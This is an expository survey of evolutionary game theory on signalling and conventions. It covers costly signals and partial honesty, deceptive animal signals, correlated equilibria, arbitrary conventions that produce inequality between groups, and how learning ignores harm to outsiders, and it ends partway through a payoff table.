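Later experiments have mostly found smaller or narrower effects than the one in Riyadh. In *Norms Behind Closed Doors* (2026), Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues studied 1,732 couples with young children in Bogotá and gave some of them personalised information about local opinion. Nearly everyone supported working mothers but underestimated how many others did. Men who received the information were 9 percentage points more likely to put their wife forward for a career-building opportunity, but women's own choices hardly changed. One to two months later, women who had received it reported searching harder for work. The effects were concentrated among women already active in the labour market.

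McCullough, McGavock and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Effects of Updating Husbands' Beliefs on Participation in Women's Household Work*, told men in rural Ethiopia how many of their peers thought it acceptable for men to do tasks that women usually did. About 91% accepted men collecting firewood, but the average guess was 80%. In preliminary results, the information made men who had underestimated this support about 11 percentage points more likely to collect firewood in the following week. It had no clear effect on childcare or laundry.

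*Leveraging Women's Views to Influence Gender Norms around Women Working* (Cameron, Contreras Suarez and Setyonaluri, 2024) reports an experiment in Indonesia that raises doubts about why such information works. People judged men's support for working mothers fairly accurately but underestimated women's by about 9 percentage points. The researchers told some of the more than 4,000 participants how many women were in favour. Participants then chose between a shopping voucher and an online career course, for themselves if they were women or for their wives if they were men. The information raised the share choosing the course from 34% to 43%.

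However, the effect was just as large among people who had *overestimated* women's support. If the information worked by correcting a mistake, those people should have become less willing to choose the course, or at least no more willing. Hearing that many people approve of something may be persuasive in itself, in which case a change in behaviour after such a message does not prove that a false belief had kept the norm in place. The Saudi results fit the original explanation better, because sign-ups rose only among men who had underestimated support.

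It is also unclear how long the effects last. Alkhuzam and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Bursztyn and David Yang, which found that corrections had larger effects immediately afterwards than on outcomes measured later. J-PAL's *The Impact of Correcting Men's Misperceptions of Beliefs about Gender* describes a trial in India with 25,000 married couples, fifty times the number of men in the Riyadh experiment, so it should be able to detect much smaller changes in whether women actually work.

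## Signals between parties whose interests differ

In a Lewis signalling game, the sender and receiver always agree on which act the receiver should choose, but a job candidate and an employer often disagree. The candidate wants the job whether or not he is qualified, while the employer wants to hire only qualified people. If candidates only had to say they were qualified, all of them would, and the employer would learn nothing. Signals can still carry some information when interests conflict, but part of it may be false, and sending it can use more resources than the information is worth.

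### Costly signals and partial honesty

The economist Michael Spence suggested that candidates can prove their quality by doing something too expensive for unqualified people. Suppose 40% of candidates are qualified, and the job is worth 1 to any candidate. The employer earns 1 for hiring a qualified candidate or turning away an unqualified one, and nothing for a wrong decision. Candidates can get a certificate that doesn't affect how well they work. If it costs unqualified candidates more than 1 and qualified ones less, only the qualified get it, and the employer hires everyone who has it. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. The biologist Amotz Zahavi applied a similar idea to animals in his handicap principle, which holds that signals are honest only if they burden the animals that send them.

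Now suppose the certificate costs a qualified candidate 0.1 and an unqualified one 0.3. If employers hired everyone with a certificate, unqualified candidates would gladly pay 0.3 for it, so complete honesty is no longer an equilibrium. But there is a hybrid equilibrium, in which signals are partly honest:

- All the qualified candidates and two thirds of the unqualified ones get the certificate.
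- Employers hire 30% of the candidates who have a certificate and nobody who doesn't.

Out of 100 candidates, 40 qualified and 40 unqualified ones then hold certificates. Employers are therefore equally likely to be right whether they hire a holder or refuse, and are willing to do either. A 30% chance of a job worth 1 exactly covers an unqualified candidate's cost of getting the certificate, so he is willing to get it or go without. Qualified candidates gain 0.2 on average. The certificate carries some information, because 50% of holders are qualified, compared with 40% of all candidates, and everyone without one is unqualified.

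If too many unqualified candidates get certificates, employers stop trusting certificates, and unqualified candidates who get one waste their money. Once enough of them stop getting certificates, employers trust certificates again. Under the replicator dynamics, a population that uses only the strategies above circles around the hybrid equilibrium, while nearby populations that also contain other strategies spiral in towards it. Huttegger and colleagues report that a little mutation makes the circling populations converge too. Pooling, where nobody gets a certificate and employers ignore certificates, is also stable.

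Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* found that populations playing Spence's game are unlikely to reach a separating equilibrium and that partly informative mixtures matter much more. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* simulated a game about begging between relatives and similarly found that, when both full and partial honesty were possible, evolution was far more likely to produce partial honesty.

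Field studies and experiments fit this picture in one respect, because the signals observed usually cost too little for the handicap principle to explain their honesty. However, low costs don't prove that the signallers are in a hybrid equilibrium. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues argue in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* that honest signallers need not bear a high cost. In Spence's game, complete honesty requires only that the certificate cost unqualified candidates more than 1, so it could be free for qualified ones.

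A signal that is sometimes false but still influences receivers would be better evidence for a hybrid equilibrium. *Partial honesty in a hummingbird polymorphism*, by Falk, Bergstrom and colleagues, reports evidence of this kind in birds. In a laboratory experiment by Rubin and colleagues, people with conflicting interests also developed partly informative signals. But *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* points out that the experiment compared them only with people whose interests were aligned, so it could not show whether the cost of signalling was responsible.

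### How small populations can stay honest

Honest signalling can also be common when signals are free and honesty isn't an equilibrium. Huttegger and colleagues give an example in which the state is High with probability 0.4 and Low otherwise. The receiver wants to match the state, but the sender always wants the receiver to choose High.

| State | Receiver does High | Receiver does Low |
|---|---|---|
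| High | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

The next table shows what individuals earn on average if everyone behaves in the same way. They all play both roles equally often.

| Behaviour | As sender | As receiver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest signals that receivers believe | 0.88 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Senders always signal High and receivers believe them | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Pooling, where receivers always do Low | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

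Senders and receivers both do better under honest signalling than under pooling, but pooling is the only kind of Nash equilibrium in this game. Honest signalling isn't an equilibrium because a sender who always signals High earns 1 instead of 0.88. Once all senders do this, receivers earn 0.6 instead of 0.4 by ignoring the signals and always choosing Low. Each change benefits whoever makes it first, but together they lower the average payoff from 0.94 to 0.54.

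Even so, a small population that followed the Moran process with strong selection and very rare mutations spent 57% of its time signalling perfectly and only 19% in Nash equilibria. Huttegger and colleagues explain that moving from pooling to honesty raises a sender's payoff by 0.40, whereas moving from honesty to lying raises it by only 0.12. A mutant that introduces honesty is therefore more likely to take over than one that introduces lying.

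This advantage fades as the population grows. The table applies the takeover formula for the Moran process to the two changes.

| Population size | Chance that one honest signaller takes over from pooling | Chance that one liar takes over from honest signallers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.8% | 15.5% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.1% |

A liar gains immediately, because everyone already believes the signals. An honest signaller in a pooling population earns no more than anyone else until there is another one to talk to. In a population of ten, a second honest signaller makes up a ninth of the first one's partners. Among a thousand, the two hardly ever meet, and chance usually eliminates them before they become common. (The full process includes other mutants as well, so these figures explain the direction of the change but don't reproduce the 57%.)

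*Evolutionary stability of honest signaling in finite populations* (2013) also found cases where honest signalling was the most common strategy without being evolutionarily stable. A game's equilibria can therefore be a poor guide to how a small group communicates.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

If sender and receiver have completely opposed interests, signals carry no information in any equilibrium. But Wagner found that a population may never settle at an equilibrium. Its behaviour can be chaotic, changing forever without repeating itself, while the signals carry varying amounts of information.

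Vieira and Fontanari (2025), in *When Less is More*, study a simpler game with regular cycles. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies. The receiver either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins by getting the result right, and the sender wins if the receiver gets it wrong. Let x be the share of senders who lie and y the share of receivers who believe. Up to a common factor that sets the speed, the replicator equations are

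dx/dt = s x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −r y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Here s and r are the stakes for senders and receivers, the difference between what each gets for winning and for losing. Lying spreads when more than half of receivers believe, and belief declines when more than half of senders lie. The population therefore cycles around the point where half of senders lie and half of receivers believe.

Reports are informative during most of the cycle. If 60% of senders lie, a receiver who hears "heads" can guess tails and win 60% of the time. But senders soon respond by telling the truth more often. Over a complete cycle, each side wins exactly half the time, as it would if receivers ignored the reports and guessed.

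In a finite population without mutation, chance eventually ends the cycle. Vieira and Fontanari found that the side with less at stake usually wins. People copy successful others more readily when the stakes are high, so strategies change faster on the side with more at stake. If that side is the senders and all the liars happen to die out, receivers can then learn to believe every report without being exploited. In very large populations, the side with less at stake wins almost every time. This result depends on lost strategies never coming back, since a single new liar could restart the cycle.

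Slow adaptation can also help for another reason. Brusse and Bruner (2017), in *Responsiveness and Robustness in the David Lewis Signaling Game*, ask why receivers don't evolve as fast as possible to keep up with manipulative senders. In their simulations of a common-interest game with two unequally likely states, signalling emerged more often when receivers evolved at half or a tenth of the senders' speed, because senders then had time to become informative before receivers stopped listening. Animals that have some interests in common and others in conflict may therefore do better if receivers respond slowly, even though this leaves receivers open to some manipulation. Brusse and Bruner offer this as a possible explanation and did not simulate a mixture of common-interest and conflicting-interest games.

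### Signals sent before another game

People can also exchange signals before they play a different game. Robert Aumann argued that this may not help in a version of the Stag Hunt, because an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (reported in Charness, 1998, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*). If a player who hunts hare gains when the other hunts stag, he will promise to hunt stag even when he plans to hunt hare. But a signal can still be useful if it shows what *type* of strategy someone follows, and selection can link signals to strategies without anyone believing a promise.

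Skyrms's *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract* describes a model in which each hunter sends a free, meaningless signal, red or green, before choosing between stag and hare. A strategy specifies which signal to send and what to do on seeing each colour, so there are eight strategies instead of two. Suppose everybody sends red and hunts hare. A few newcomers send green, hunt stag with anyone else who sends green, and hunt hare with everyone else. The newcomers earn 3 with the original hunters, who also earn 3 with each other. But the newcomers earn 4 with each other, so they spread. Without signals, a stag hunter among hare hunters would earn nothing.

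The natives can make this harder by using both colours. Suppose they spread themselves evenly over k signals and always hunt hare. If newcomers who share one signal make up a fraction m of the population, their average payoff is 4m + 3(1 − m)(1 − 1/k). This exceeds the natives' 3 when

m > 3/(k + 3)

With one signal, which is equivalent to none, the newcomers must make up more than 75% of the population. With two signals they need 60%, and with five only 37.5%. Signals thus enlarge the basin of attraction of stag hunting even if they start out meaningless.

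The signals may not mean anything at the end either, because once everyone hunts stag, the colour no longer predicts anything. An observer who saw only the final population would not know that signals had helped to create it. In *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information* (2002), Skyrms found the same effect in a bargaining game. Players could demand a third, a half or two thirds of a resource, and got nothing if their demands added up to more than the whole. Adding three signals increased the number of strategies from three to 81 and made an equal split much more likely.

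Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Skyrms studied signals in small populations with rare mutations. In a Stag Hunt where the population favoured hare without signals, four or five signals were enough for it to favour stag. With six signals, a population could spend most of its time cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, even though defection is the only equilibrium.

Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4 and leaves the cooperator 1. In a population of defectors who all send red, mutants can send green and cooperate only with others who send green. They earn 2 with red senders and 3 with each other, so they can take over. Then a new mutant appears that sends green but defects. It earns 4 from every cooperator, and the population soon returns to defection. Cooperation can begin again when mutants find a signal that nobody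 is using.

Having more signals makes cooperation more common in this cycle. The figures here assume that every strategy is equally likely to arise by mutation, that defectors always defect, and that cooperators defect against anyone whose signal differs from their own. With two signals, one mutant in eight can restart cooperation and one in four can exploit it. With six, about one in five can restart it and one in 12 can exploit it. Cooperation therefore begins sooner and lasts longer, but mutants can still exploit it.

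### Lying and what signals mean

Calling such a mimic deceptive suggests that its signal is false, but it is hard to say how a signal without an agreed meaning could be false. In *Signals*, Skyrms starts with how a signal changes the probabilities of the different states. A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other. It is deceptive if senders systematically use it in this way to benefit themselves at the receiver's expense.

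Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of *Photinus* females and eat the males that approach. Suppose nine in ten of these flashes come from *Photinus* females. A *Photuris* female's flash then makes a willing mate seem 90% likely when there is none. She gets a meal and the male dies, so her signal is deceptive on Skyrms's account.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch raised a problem for theories of this kind. A flash that both species use carries the information that the sender is a willing mate *or* a hungry predator, which is always true. A theory based only on information can therefore explain how a flash misleads a male, but not why it is false.

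Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, accept that the information a signal carries can differ from what it means. They propose that a signal gets its meaning from situations in which sender and receiver have common interests. The flash used between *Photinus* females and males means that a female is ready to mate, so it is false when a predator sends it. Likewise, "wolf" keeps its meaning however often bored boys raise a false alarm.

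Birch's own solution is to take a signal's meaning from the nearest separating equilibrium. This usually gives the same meaning as Skyrms and Barrett's proposal, but not always. In the partial pooling equilibrium discussed earlier, senders use signal A for states 1 and 2, and either B or C for state 3. If senders rarely use B, and receivers nearly always take A to mean state 1, the nearest separating equilibrium is one where B means state 2. Birch's solution would then say that B means state 2, even though nobody ever sends B in that state. Skyrms and Barrett's proposal avoids this result, but they admit that it assigns no meaning if sender and receiver never have common interests.

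They also show how simple learners could learn to lie. Capuchin monkeys sometimes give false alarm calls to scare more dominant monkeys away from food. In the model, two urn learners first develop an alarm call in a Lewis game where a predator is present half the time. The sender then gets two more urns, one for ordinary situations and one for safe opportunities to steal food, which make up a quarter of all rounds. It learns in each case whether to signal honestly or raise a false alarm. After a million rounds, the sender's lies succeeded at about 90% of the safe opportunities, and it rarely lied otherwise.

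The receiver keeps responding because an alarm is still true about two times in three. Its success rate falls to just under 75%, but would be only 50% if it ignored the calls. If opportunities to lie become much more common, the alarm eventually stops being informative, and the sender can no longer use it to deceive.

### When honesty leaves both sides worse off

The monkey that hears some false alarms is still better off listening, but in other games even completely honest signals can make both participants worse off. In John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, one relative has water that the other may need. Suppose the donor is certain to survive if she keeps the water but has only an 80% chance if she gives it away. The recipient is thirsty half the time. He is certain to survive with the water. Without it, he dies if he is thirsty and has a 70% chance of surviving if he is not. Each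 values the other's survival half as much as their own.

Even when the recipient isn't thirsty, he would like the donor's water. It would raise his chance of survival by 0.3 and lower hers by 0.2. Her loss counts as 0.1 to him, so he would gain 0.2 overall. A request must therefore reduce his chance of survival by at least 20%, or he will ask when he doesn't need the water. The table compares honest requests that carry this 20% reduction with a donor who always gives without being asked.

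| | His survival | Her survival | His payoff | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest requests | 75% | 90% | 1.20 | 1.275 |
| Always give, no requests | 100% | 80% | 1.40 | 1.30 |

Both parties do better without the signal, a problem that Carl Bergstrom and colleagues identified in 1997. According to Quanta Magazine (2013), they doubted whether evolution could arrive at honest signalling that left both worse off. In *Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025), reinforcement learners mostly settled on giving without a signal when the payoffs favoured it. However, the relatives in these experiments were either always thirsty or never thirsty, so a signal could convey no information.

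Whether senders benefit from a signal depends on what receivers would do without it. In Spence's example, only 40% of candidates are qualified, so employers without information would hire nobody. The hybrid equilibrium gives qualified candidates a payoff of 0.2 instead of 0, but employers are still right only 60% of the time, the same as if they hired nobody. If 60% of candidates were qualified, employers without information would hire everyone. If getting a perfectly accurate certificate then reduced a qualified candidate's payoff by 0.1, introducing it would raise employers' average payoff from 0.6 to 1 but lower candidates' from 1 to 0.54.

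## Conventions keyed to a difference between people

People whose interests conflict can sometimes avoid a fight without exchanging signals. If both can see the same difference between them, such as which of them arrived first, they can use it to decide who gives way. Both usually gain from such a rule. But some differences, like sex or skin colour, stay the same from one meeting to the next, and a rule based on these makes the same people give way every time.

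### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. *Quasi-Conventions* (Skyrms 2023) uses the following payoffs from Aumann.

| | The other drives on | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| Swerve | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The game has two strict Nash equilibria. In each, one driver swerves and the other drives on, so one of them always does better. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver independently swerves two times in three. They then crash one time in nine, and each averages 7 × ⅔ = 4⅔. (Skyrms gives 4⅓, apparently by mistake.)

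The drivers could instead toss a coin to decide who swerves. They would never crash, and each would average 4½. A coin toss clearly helped the two friends choosing a restaurant, but here it leaves the drivers slightly worse off than acting independently, because it rules out the outcome with the highest total payoff, in which both swerve.

Aumann found a better lottery. It picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both drivers swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second does. Each driver learns only their own instruction. The average payoff is (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, and both drivers have reason to obey. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and swerving gives 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so obeying gives 4 on average and driving on gives 3½.

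A lottery that everyone has reason to obey in this way is a correlated equilibrium. Let P(a, b) be the probability that it picks act a for a player and act b for the other, and let u(a, b) be the player's payoff. For every act a that the lottery might pick and every alternative a′,

Σ P(a, b) u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(a, b) u(a′, b)

where the sums run over the other player's acts b. The equilibrium is strict if disobeying always pays less. Nobody has to run the lottery, since a traffic light or the order of arrival can do the same job.

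In *Convention as correlated equilibrium* (1995), Vanderschraaf proposed that conventions are correlated equilibria. As Lewis wanted, anyone who departs from one alone expects to do worse, and a different one could have served instead. They also include arrangements, like Aumann's lottery, that leave everyone better off than taking turns would. Vanderschraaf added that people following a convention should want their intended acts to be common knowledge. This condition suits traffic lights better than Chicken, where a driver who is about to swerve would rather the other didn't know. Skyrms states the definition without it.

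### Agreements that the loser wants to break

Skyrms considers whether to widen the definition further. In a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to commit to the lottery before they learn which act it assigns them. The inequality is the same, except that the sums run over every pair of acts, so committing only has to give at least as high an average payoff as always doing a′.

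Suppose Xena and Yvette contribute x and y to a shared project. Xena's payoff is x + 4y − (x + y)², and Yvette's is the same with x and y swapped. At a Nash equilibrium their contributions add up to ½ and their payoffs average 1. If they toss a coin and the loser contributes 1 while the winner contributes nothing, the winner gets 3 and the loser 0. Each therefore expects 1½ before the toss and can't do better by refusing to take part. But after the toss, the loser could get ¼ instead of 0 by contributing only ½.

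Skyrms calls such arrangements quasi-conventions. He denies that they are conventions in their own right, because a rational loser would back out. They can last only as part of a larger practice that gives people a reason to honour the result.

The experiments he reviews mostly fit this view. In one, a version of Chicken, people tended to follow recommendations that formed a good correlated equilibrium, but not recommendations that would have paid even more without being an equilibrium. In another, a large majority refused to commit to a coarse correlated equilibrium and played a Nash equilibrium that paid less. The second result is weak evidence, because the Nash equilibrium in that game was unusually easy to find.

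### Ownership, arrival or thumb length?

Animals often fight harder for a territory they already hold, and intruders give way. In 1976, John Maynard Smith and the biologist G. A. Parker explained this as a way to avoid damaging fights. But they noticed that the opposite rule, under which owners give way to intruders, would avoid fights just as well. Ilan Eshel later added that people could give priority to whoever has the longer thumb.

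One possible answer is that a territory is worth more to its owner, who knows where to find food and shelter. Another is that ownership is more salient than thumb length. Herrmann and Skyrms (2025), in *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions*, studied instead how a population acquires any such rule. In their model, two aggressive individuals ("hawks") get 0 each when they meet, and two passive ones ("doves") get 2 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 1.

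The population starts as an urn with one ball for a hawk, one for a dove, and two special balls that introduce new rules. Each round goes as follows.

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back.
2. If it is the first special ball, add an individual who plays hawk when its own value of some new trait is larger than its opponent's, and dove otherwise. The trait might be thumb length the first time and the brightness of its plumage the next.
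3. If it is the second special ball, do the same with a rule that favours the smaller value.
4. If it is an ordinary ball, pair off 1% of the population (at least two individuals) to play the game. Each then gains offspring in proportion to its payoff. They inherit its strategy but get random values for every trait.

Two individuals who follow the same rule never clash, and each gets an average payoff of 2. Two whose rules use different traits average 1½, and two who follow opposite rules about the same trait average 1. In a population split evenly between hawks and doves, everyone averages 1½. A newcomer who follows a rule also averages 1½ against them, but 2 against others who follow the same rule, so the rule tends to spread.

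After 100 rounds, a single rule had spread to more than three quarters of the population in only 5.6% of runs, rising to 26.2% after 600 rounds. Early rules had an advantage, but 40.6% of the rules that took over were not the first to appear, and 21.2% were third or later. If people think of the most salient differences first, rules based on those differences are more likely to take over, but not certain to. Nobody dies in this model, and the traits don't affect who would win a fight, so it cannot show how common such conventions are in nature.

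The cue that individuals settle on may also depend on whether they can choose whom to meet. Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, simulated agents who learned from reward how to behave as visitors and as hosts. When agents visited each other at random and the payoffs favoured neither role, they were as likely to learn that hosts give way as that visitors do. When they could also learn from reward whom to visit, they usually learned that hosts give way.

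The convention of giving way at home and being aggressive when visiting begins when an agent starts to give way at home. This attracts visitors, who learn to be aggressive when they visit, and their aggression teaches the host to keep giving way. When such a host visits another like it, it learns to be aggressive away from home too, and the convention then spreads to everyone else. The opposite convention, in which visitors give way to owners, won regularly only when the payoffs strongly favoured it.

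Foley and colleagues conclude that animals defend territories mainly because the territories are valuable, rather than because ownership is a convenient way to avoid fights. But hosts in their model never lose their homes by giving way. The result is therefore better evidence about hospitality than about property, because an owner who gives way can lose the property.

### When the same people always give way

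A person may be the owner in one dispute and the intruder in the next, but their thumb length stays the same. In Herrmann and Skyrms's model, under a convention that favours long thumbs, the person with the longer thumb plays hawk and gets 3, while the other gives way and gets 1. Someone whose thumb is longer than those of a fraction s of the population therefore averages 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s. Those with the longest thumbs average almost 3 and those with the shortest little more than 1, even though they are otherwise identical. The short-thumbed still do best by giving way, because they would get nothing from fighting a hawk.

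The philosopher Cailin O'Connor similarly argues in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) that gender, including gender roles, exists because it helps people divide labour. In an example from Watkins and Smead's review of the book (2020), two people each do task A or task B. They earn nothing if both do the same task. If they do different ones, whoever does A earns 1 and whoever does B earns 3. A population that ignores sex settles at a quarter doing A and three quarters doing B, and each person earns ¾ on average.

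Suppose that in mixed pairs one sex always does A and the other always does B. If half of all meetings are mixed, the first sex averages a payoff of 0.875 and the second 1.875. Both gain from the convention, but the second gains nine times as much. A member of the first sex who insisted on doing B would get 0 in mixed pairs instead of 1.

Watkins and Smead object that sex isn't an especially efficient cue. With three equally common eye colours, two people who meet at random would differ in eye colour two times in three, and they would almost always differ in height. In 1,000 simulated populations that could use any of these cues, 29.6% came to use sex, 45% eye colour and 25.3% height. Height had only one strategy in the contest, while the others had two each. Watkins and Smead conclude that people use sex because it was already salient, not because it works best. Their simulations assume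 that people meet at random, but O'Connor also relies on the many households that contain one man and one woman, where sex always distinguishes the two.

### Bargaining between groups

In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) showed that inequality can also arise when people bargain over something they could share equally. In their model, two agents each demand 30%, 50% or 70% of a pie. Each gets what it demanded if the demands total no more than 100%, and otherwise both get nothing.

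| | The other demands 70 | The other demands 50 | The other demands 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 70 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| Demand 50 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 |
| Demand 30 | 30, 70 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

Agents meet at random and learn much as in Young's adaptive play, except that each relies only on its own last few encounters.

If all the agents look alike, they often learn to demand half. But they can also get stuck in a state where some demand 70 percent of the pie and others 30 percent. Two agents' demands then often add up to more than the whole pie or leave part of it unclaimed. In one run, agents averaged only about a quarter of the pie.

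Suppose each agent has blue or brown eyes and keeps separate memories of the two groups. Eye colour has no effect on what anyone can do or deserves. If several brown-eyed agents happen to meet blue-eyed agents who demand 70, they start asking blue-eyed agents for only 30, and blue-eyed agents learn that demanding 70 works. Eventually, everyone correctly expects blue-eyed agents to get more.

This convention wastes none of the pie, so it fails only the standard of fairness. Brown-eyed agents take part in the bargain themselves, and each does best by accepting 30, because demanding 50 from a blue-eyed agent would get them nothing. Blue-eyed agents would do better by demanding 50 only if more than two sevenths of brown-eyed agents held out for 50 at the same time. Until the blue-eyed agents gave in, their bargains with those who held out would fail.

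Equal division is stochastically stable, which means it prevails in the very long run if mistakes are rare. But the time needed to reach it grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memories. Even with ten identical agents who each remembered 18 encounters, moving from the quarrelsome state to equal division took about a million periods. Axtell and colleagues note that people could never have that many encounters. They also found that discriminatory conventions can last for a very long time.

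### Why a minority may come off worse

In this model, two groups of equal size are equally likely to end up with the advantage. Justin Bruner showed that a difference in size alone can make one group more likely to get it. Suppose two people in a population of 20 belong to a minority, and people meet at random. A minority member meets someone from the majority 18 times in 19, while a majority member meets someone from the minority only twice in 19. The minority therefore learns how to deal with the majority much faster than the majority learns to deal with the minority.

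Learning fast can be a disadvantage. If both groups start out making varied demands, a low demand may be the safest reply. The minority learns to make low demands first, and the majority then learns to take advantage of them. Researchers call this the cultural Red King effect, after a similar effect in biology, where the slower-evolving of two cooperating species can get the better deal. (The name reverses the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species have to evolve quickly to keep up.)

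In *The Cultural Red King Effect*, O'Connor (2017) tested the idea in a version of Axtell and colleagues' model where agents demand a low share, half, or a high share of a pie worth 10. When the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5, a smaller minority was more likely to end up with the low share. When it was 1 or 2, being in a minority became an advantage, but the effect was weaker because the groups usually settled on equal shares.

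A calculation suggests why the effect reverses. Against someone equally likely to make any of the three demands, a low demand always earns L, while a high demand earns 10 − L one time in three. The low demand therefore earns more on average only if L is above 2.5.

Some realistic additions to the model hurt the minority. If agents are averse to risk, a small but guaranteed share becomes more attractive, and the minority does worse even when the low demand is 2. Suspicion of strangers, modelled as a tendency to open with a high demand against an unfamiliar group, has a similar effect. With a low demand of 3 and a majority of 90%, the majority ended up with the high share in about 20% of runs when agents had no such suspicion, rising to about 85% as the suspicion grew stronger.

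### A laboratory test

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, looked for the effect in people. They ran 14 sessions of 100 rounds, ten online and four in a laboratory. Each session had a group of six and a group of two, but the participants didn't know that there were groups. In every round, the two people in the smaller group each played against someone from the larger group, so they played all 100 rounds while the others averaged 33.

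Players could ask for 4 or 6 out of 10. The researchers left out 5 because people in experiments are strongly drawn to equal splits. Players earned $7 plus their average payoff in five randomly chosen rounds.

In the first 20 rounds, the two groups made low demands almost equally often. In the last 20, the minority did so 69% of the time and the majority 50%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but with only 14 sessions the test had just a 58% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Mohseni and colleagues call the result "suggestive rather than conclusive". The minority made low demands more often in nine of the 14 sessions, and a count of at least nine would occur by chance about one time in five. The evidence for the effect therefore comes mostly from a few sessions with large differences. This evidence also has little bearing on bargaining where people can split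 things equally.

### How much does group size explain?

The effect of group size depends on the game and on how people start playing it. In *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, Amadae and Watts (2022) simulated two groups playing a game like Chicken. In their main version, majorities tended to win when the loss from a fight was more than twice the value of the prize, and minorities when it was less. But when everyone started aggressively, the majority won for almost any size of loss, and when everyone started peacefully, the minority did. In both cases the minority adapted first, by giving way to aggressive opponents or taking advantage of peaceful ones. Bruner found no effect under a learning rule in which both groups adapt at the same speed.

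Watkins and Smead argue that power and historical precedent explain most real inequality better than group size does. Under apartheid in South Africa, for example, a powerful minority oppressed the majority. Group size also can't explain inequality between men and women in general, since the two groups are about equally large. It might matter in a profession like law, though, which women entered as a small minority.

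Precedent and group size can together disadvantage a minority. In another of O'Connor's simulations, some agents began by following an existing norm that favoured the majority. The minority adapted to it quickly and became more likely to end up with the low share, even in games where learning fast would otherwise have helped them. Mohseni and colleagues add that training people to be less prejudiced may not be enough to remove such a convention, because self-interested learning can produce it without any prejudice.

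## Why the process ignores harm to outsiders

A minority that ends up with the smaller share still takes part in the bargain, so its payoffs help determine which convention emerges. Outsiders' payoffs have no influence because selection and learning depend only on what the participants earn. A convention that badly harms outsiders can therefore spread just as fast as one that doesn't affect them.

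### An outsider with no move

Suppose two burglars watch a pair of houses, one of which is empty each night. The lookout sees which house is empty and signals with a red or green torch. His partner sees only the torch and breaks into one of the houses. If he picks the empty house, each burglar gains 1 and the owner loses h. If he picks the occupied house, he runs away and nobody gains or loses anything. This is the smallest Lewis game with an outsider, the owner, added.

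In a large population of such burglars, the share of lookouts with plan i still grows at the rate xᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where both payoffs are the lookouts' own. The partners' equation has the same form. Neither equation contains h, and the owners have no equation because they have no strategies that could become more or less common.

The other processes leave out h as well. Urn learners add balls according to their own rewards, and players who predict one another choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. In Young's adaptive play, the number of mistakes needed to leave a convention depends on when the participants' best replies change, and the owner does not affect when that happens.

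If the burglars succeed with probability p, they gain 2p between them and the owner loses hp. Total welfare is therefore

T = 2p − hp = (2 − h)p

Better communication raises the total if h is less than 2, although the owner still loses, and lowers it if h is more than 2. With h = 3, for example, T is −½ when the signals mean nothing and −1 in a signalling system. When the two states are equally likely, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system, so these burglars are practically certain to reach the lowest possible total.

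Total welfare, T, also falls throughout the process. The participants' average payoff, W, is the potential function of this process and equals p, so T changes at 2 − h times the rate of W. Since W never falls, T never rises if h is above 2. With h = 3, T falls exactly as fast as W rises.

Society is then better off when communication fails. With three houses, burglars stuck in partial pooling succeed only two times in three, so T is −⅔ instead of −1. The code would spread no faster even if h were negative and outsiders gained from every success.

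### Harm that everyone shares

One might expect harm to count if it fell on the participants' own population. Suppose that each success in a signalling game releases smoke, which spreads evenly and costs everybody kp when the success rate is p. A plan that would otherwise earn uᵢ now earns uᵢ − kp, and the average falls from ū to ū − kp. The difference between them is

(uᵢ − kp) − (ū − kp) = uᵢ − ū

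The harm falls equally on agents who use the code and agents who don't, so it cancels when selection compares their payoffs. If everyone plays both roles equally often, the average payoff is (1 − k)p, where p is the success rate and k is the harm from each success. With k = 1.5, the average payoff falls from −0.25 to −0.5 as the success rate rises from a half to 1, yet selection favours the code throughout.

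In a small population that follows the Moran process, shared harm slightly strengthens selection. It subtracts the same amount from every individual's fitness, which increases the ratio of higher fitness to lower fitness. People who calculate their best reply would count their own share of the smoke they cause, but among a thousand people that share is only a thousandth of the total.

### A small gain for two and a large loss for a third

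In the burglars' game, the burglars can spare the owner only by communicating badly. But people often can choose between two conventions that both work, one of which does less harm. Bland and Nikiforakis (2013) studied such a choice in *Tacit Coordination in Games with Third-Party Externalities*. Two players separately choose H or L, while a third person, the outsider, has no choice. The table lists the payoffs to the two players and then to the outsider.

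| | The other chooses H | The other chooses L |
|---|---|---|
| Choose H | 7, 7, z | 0, 0, 0 |
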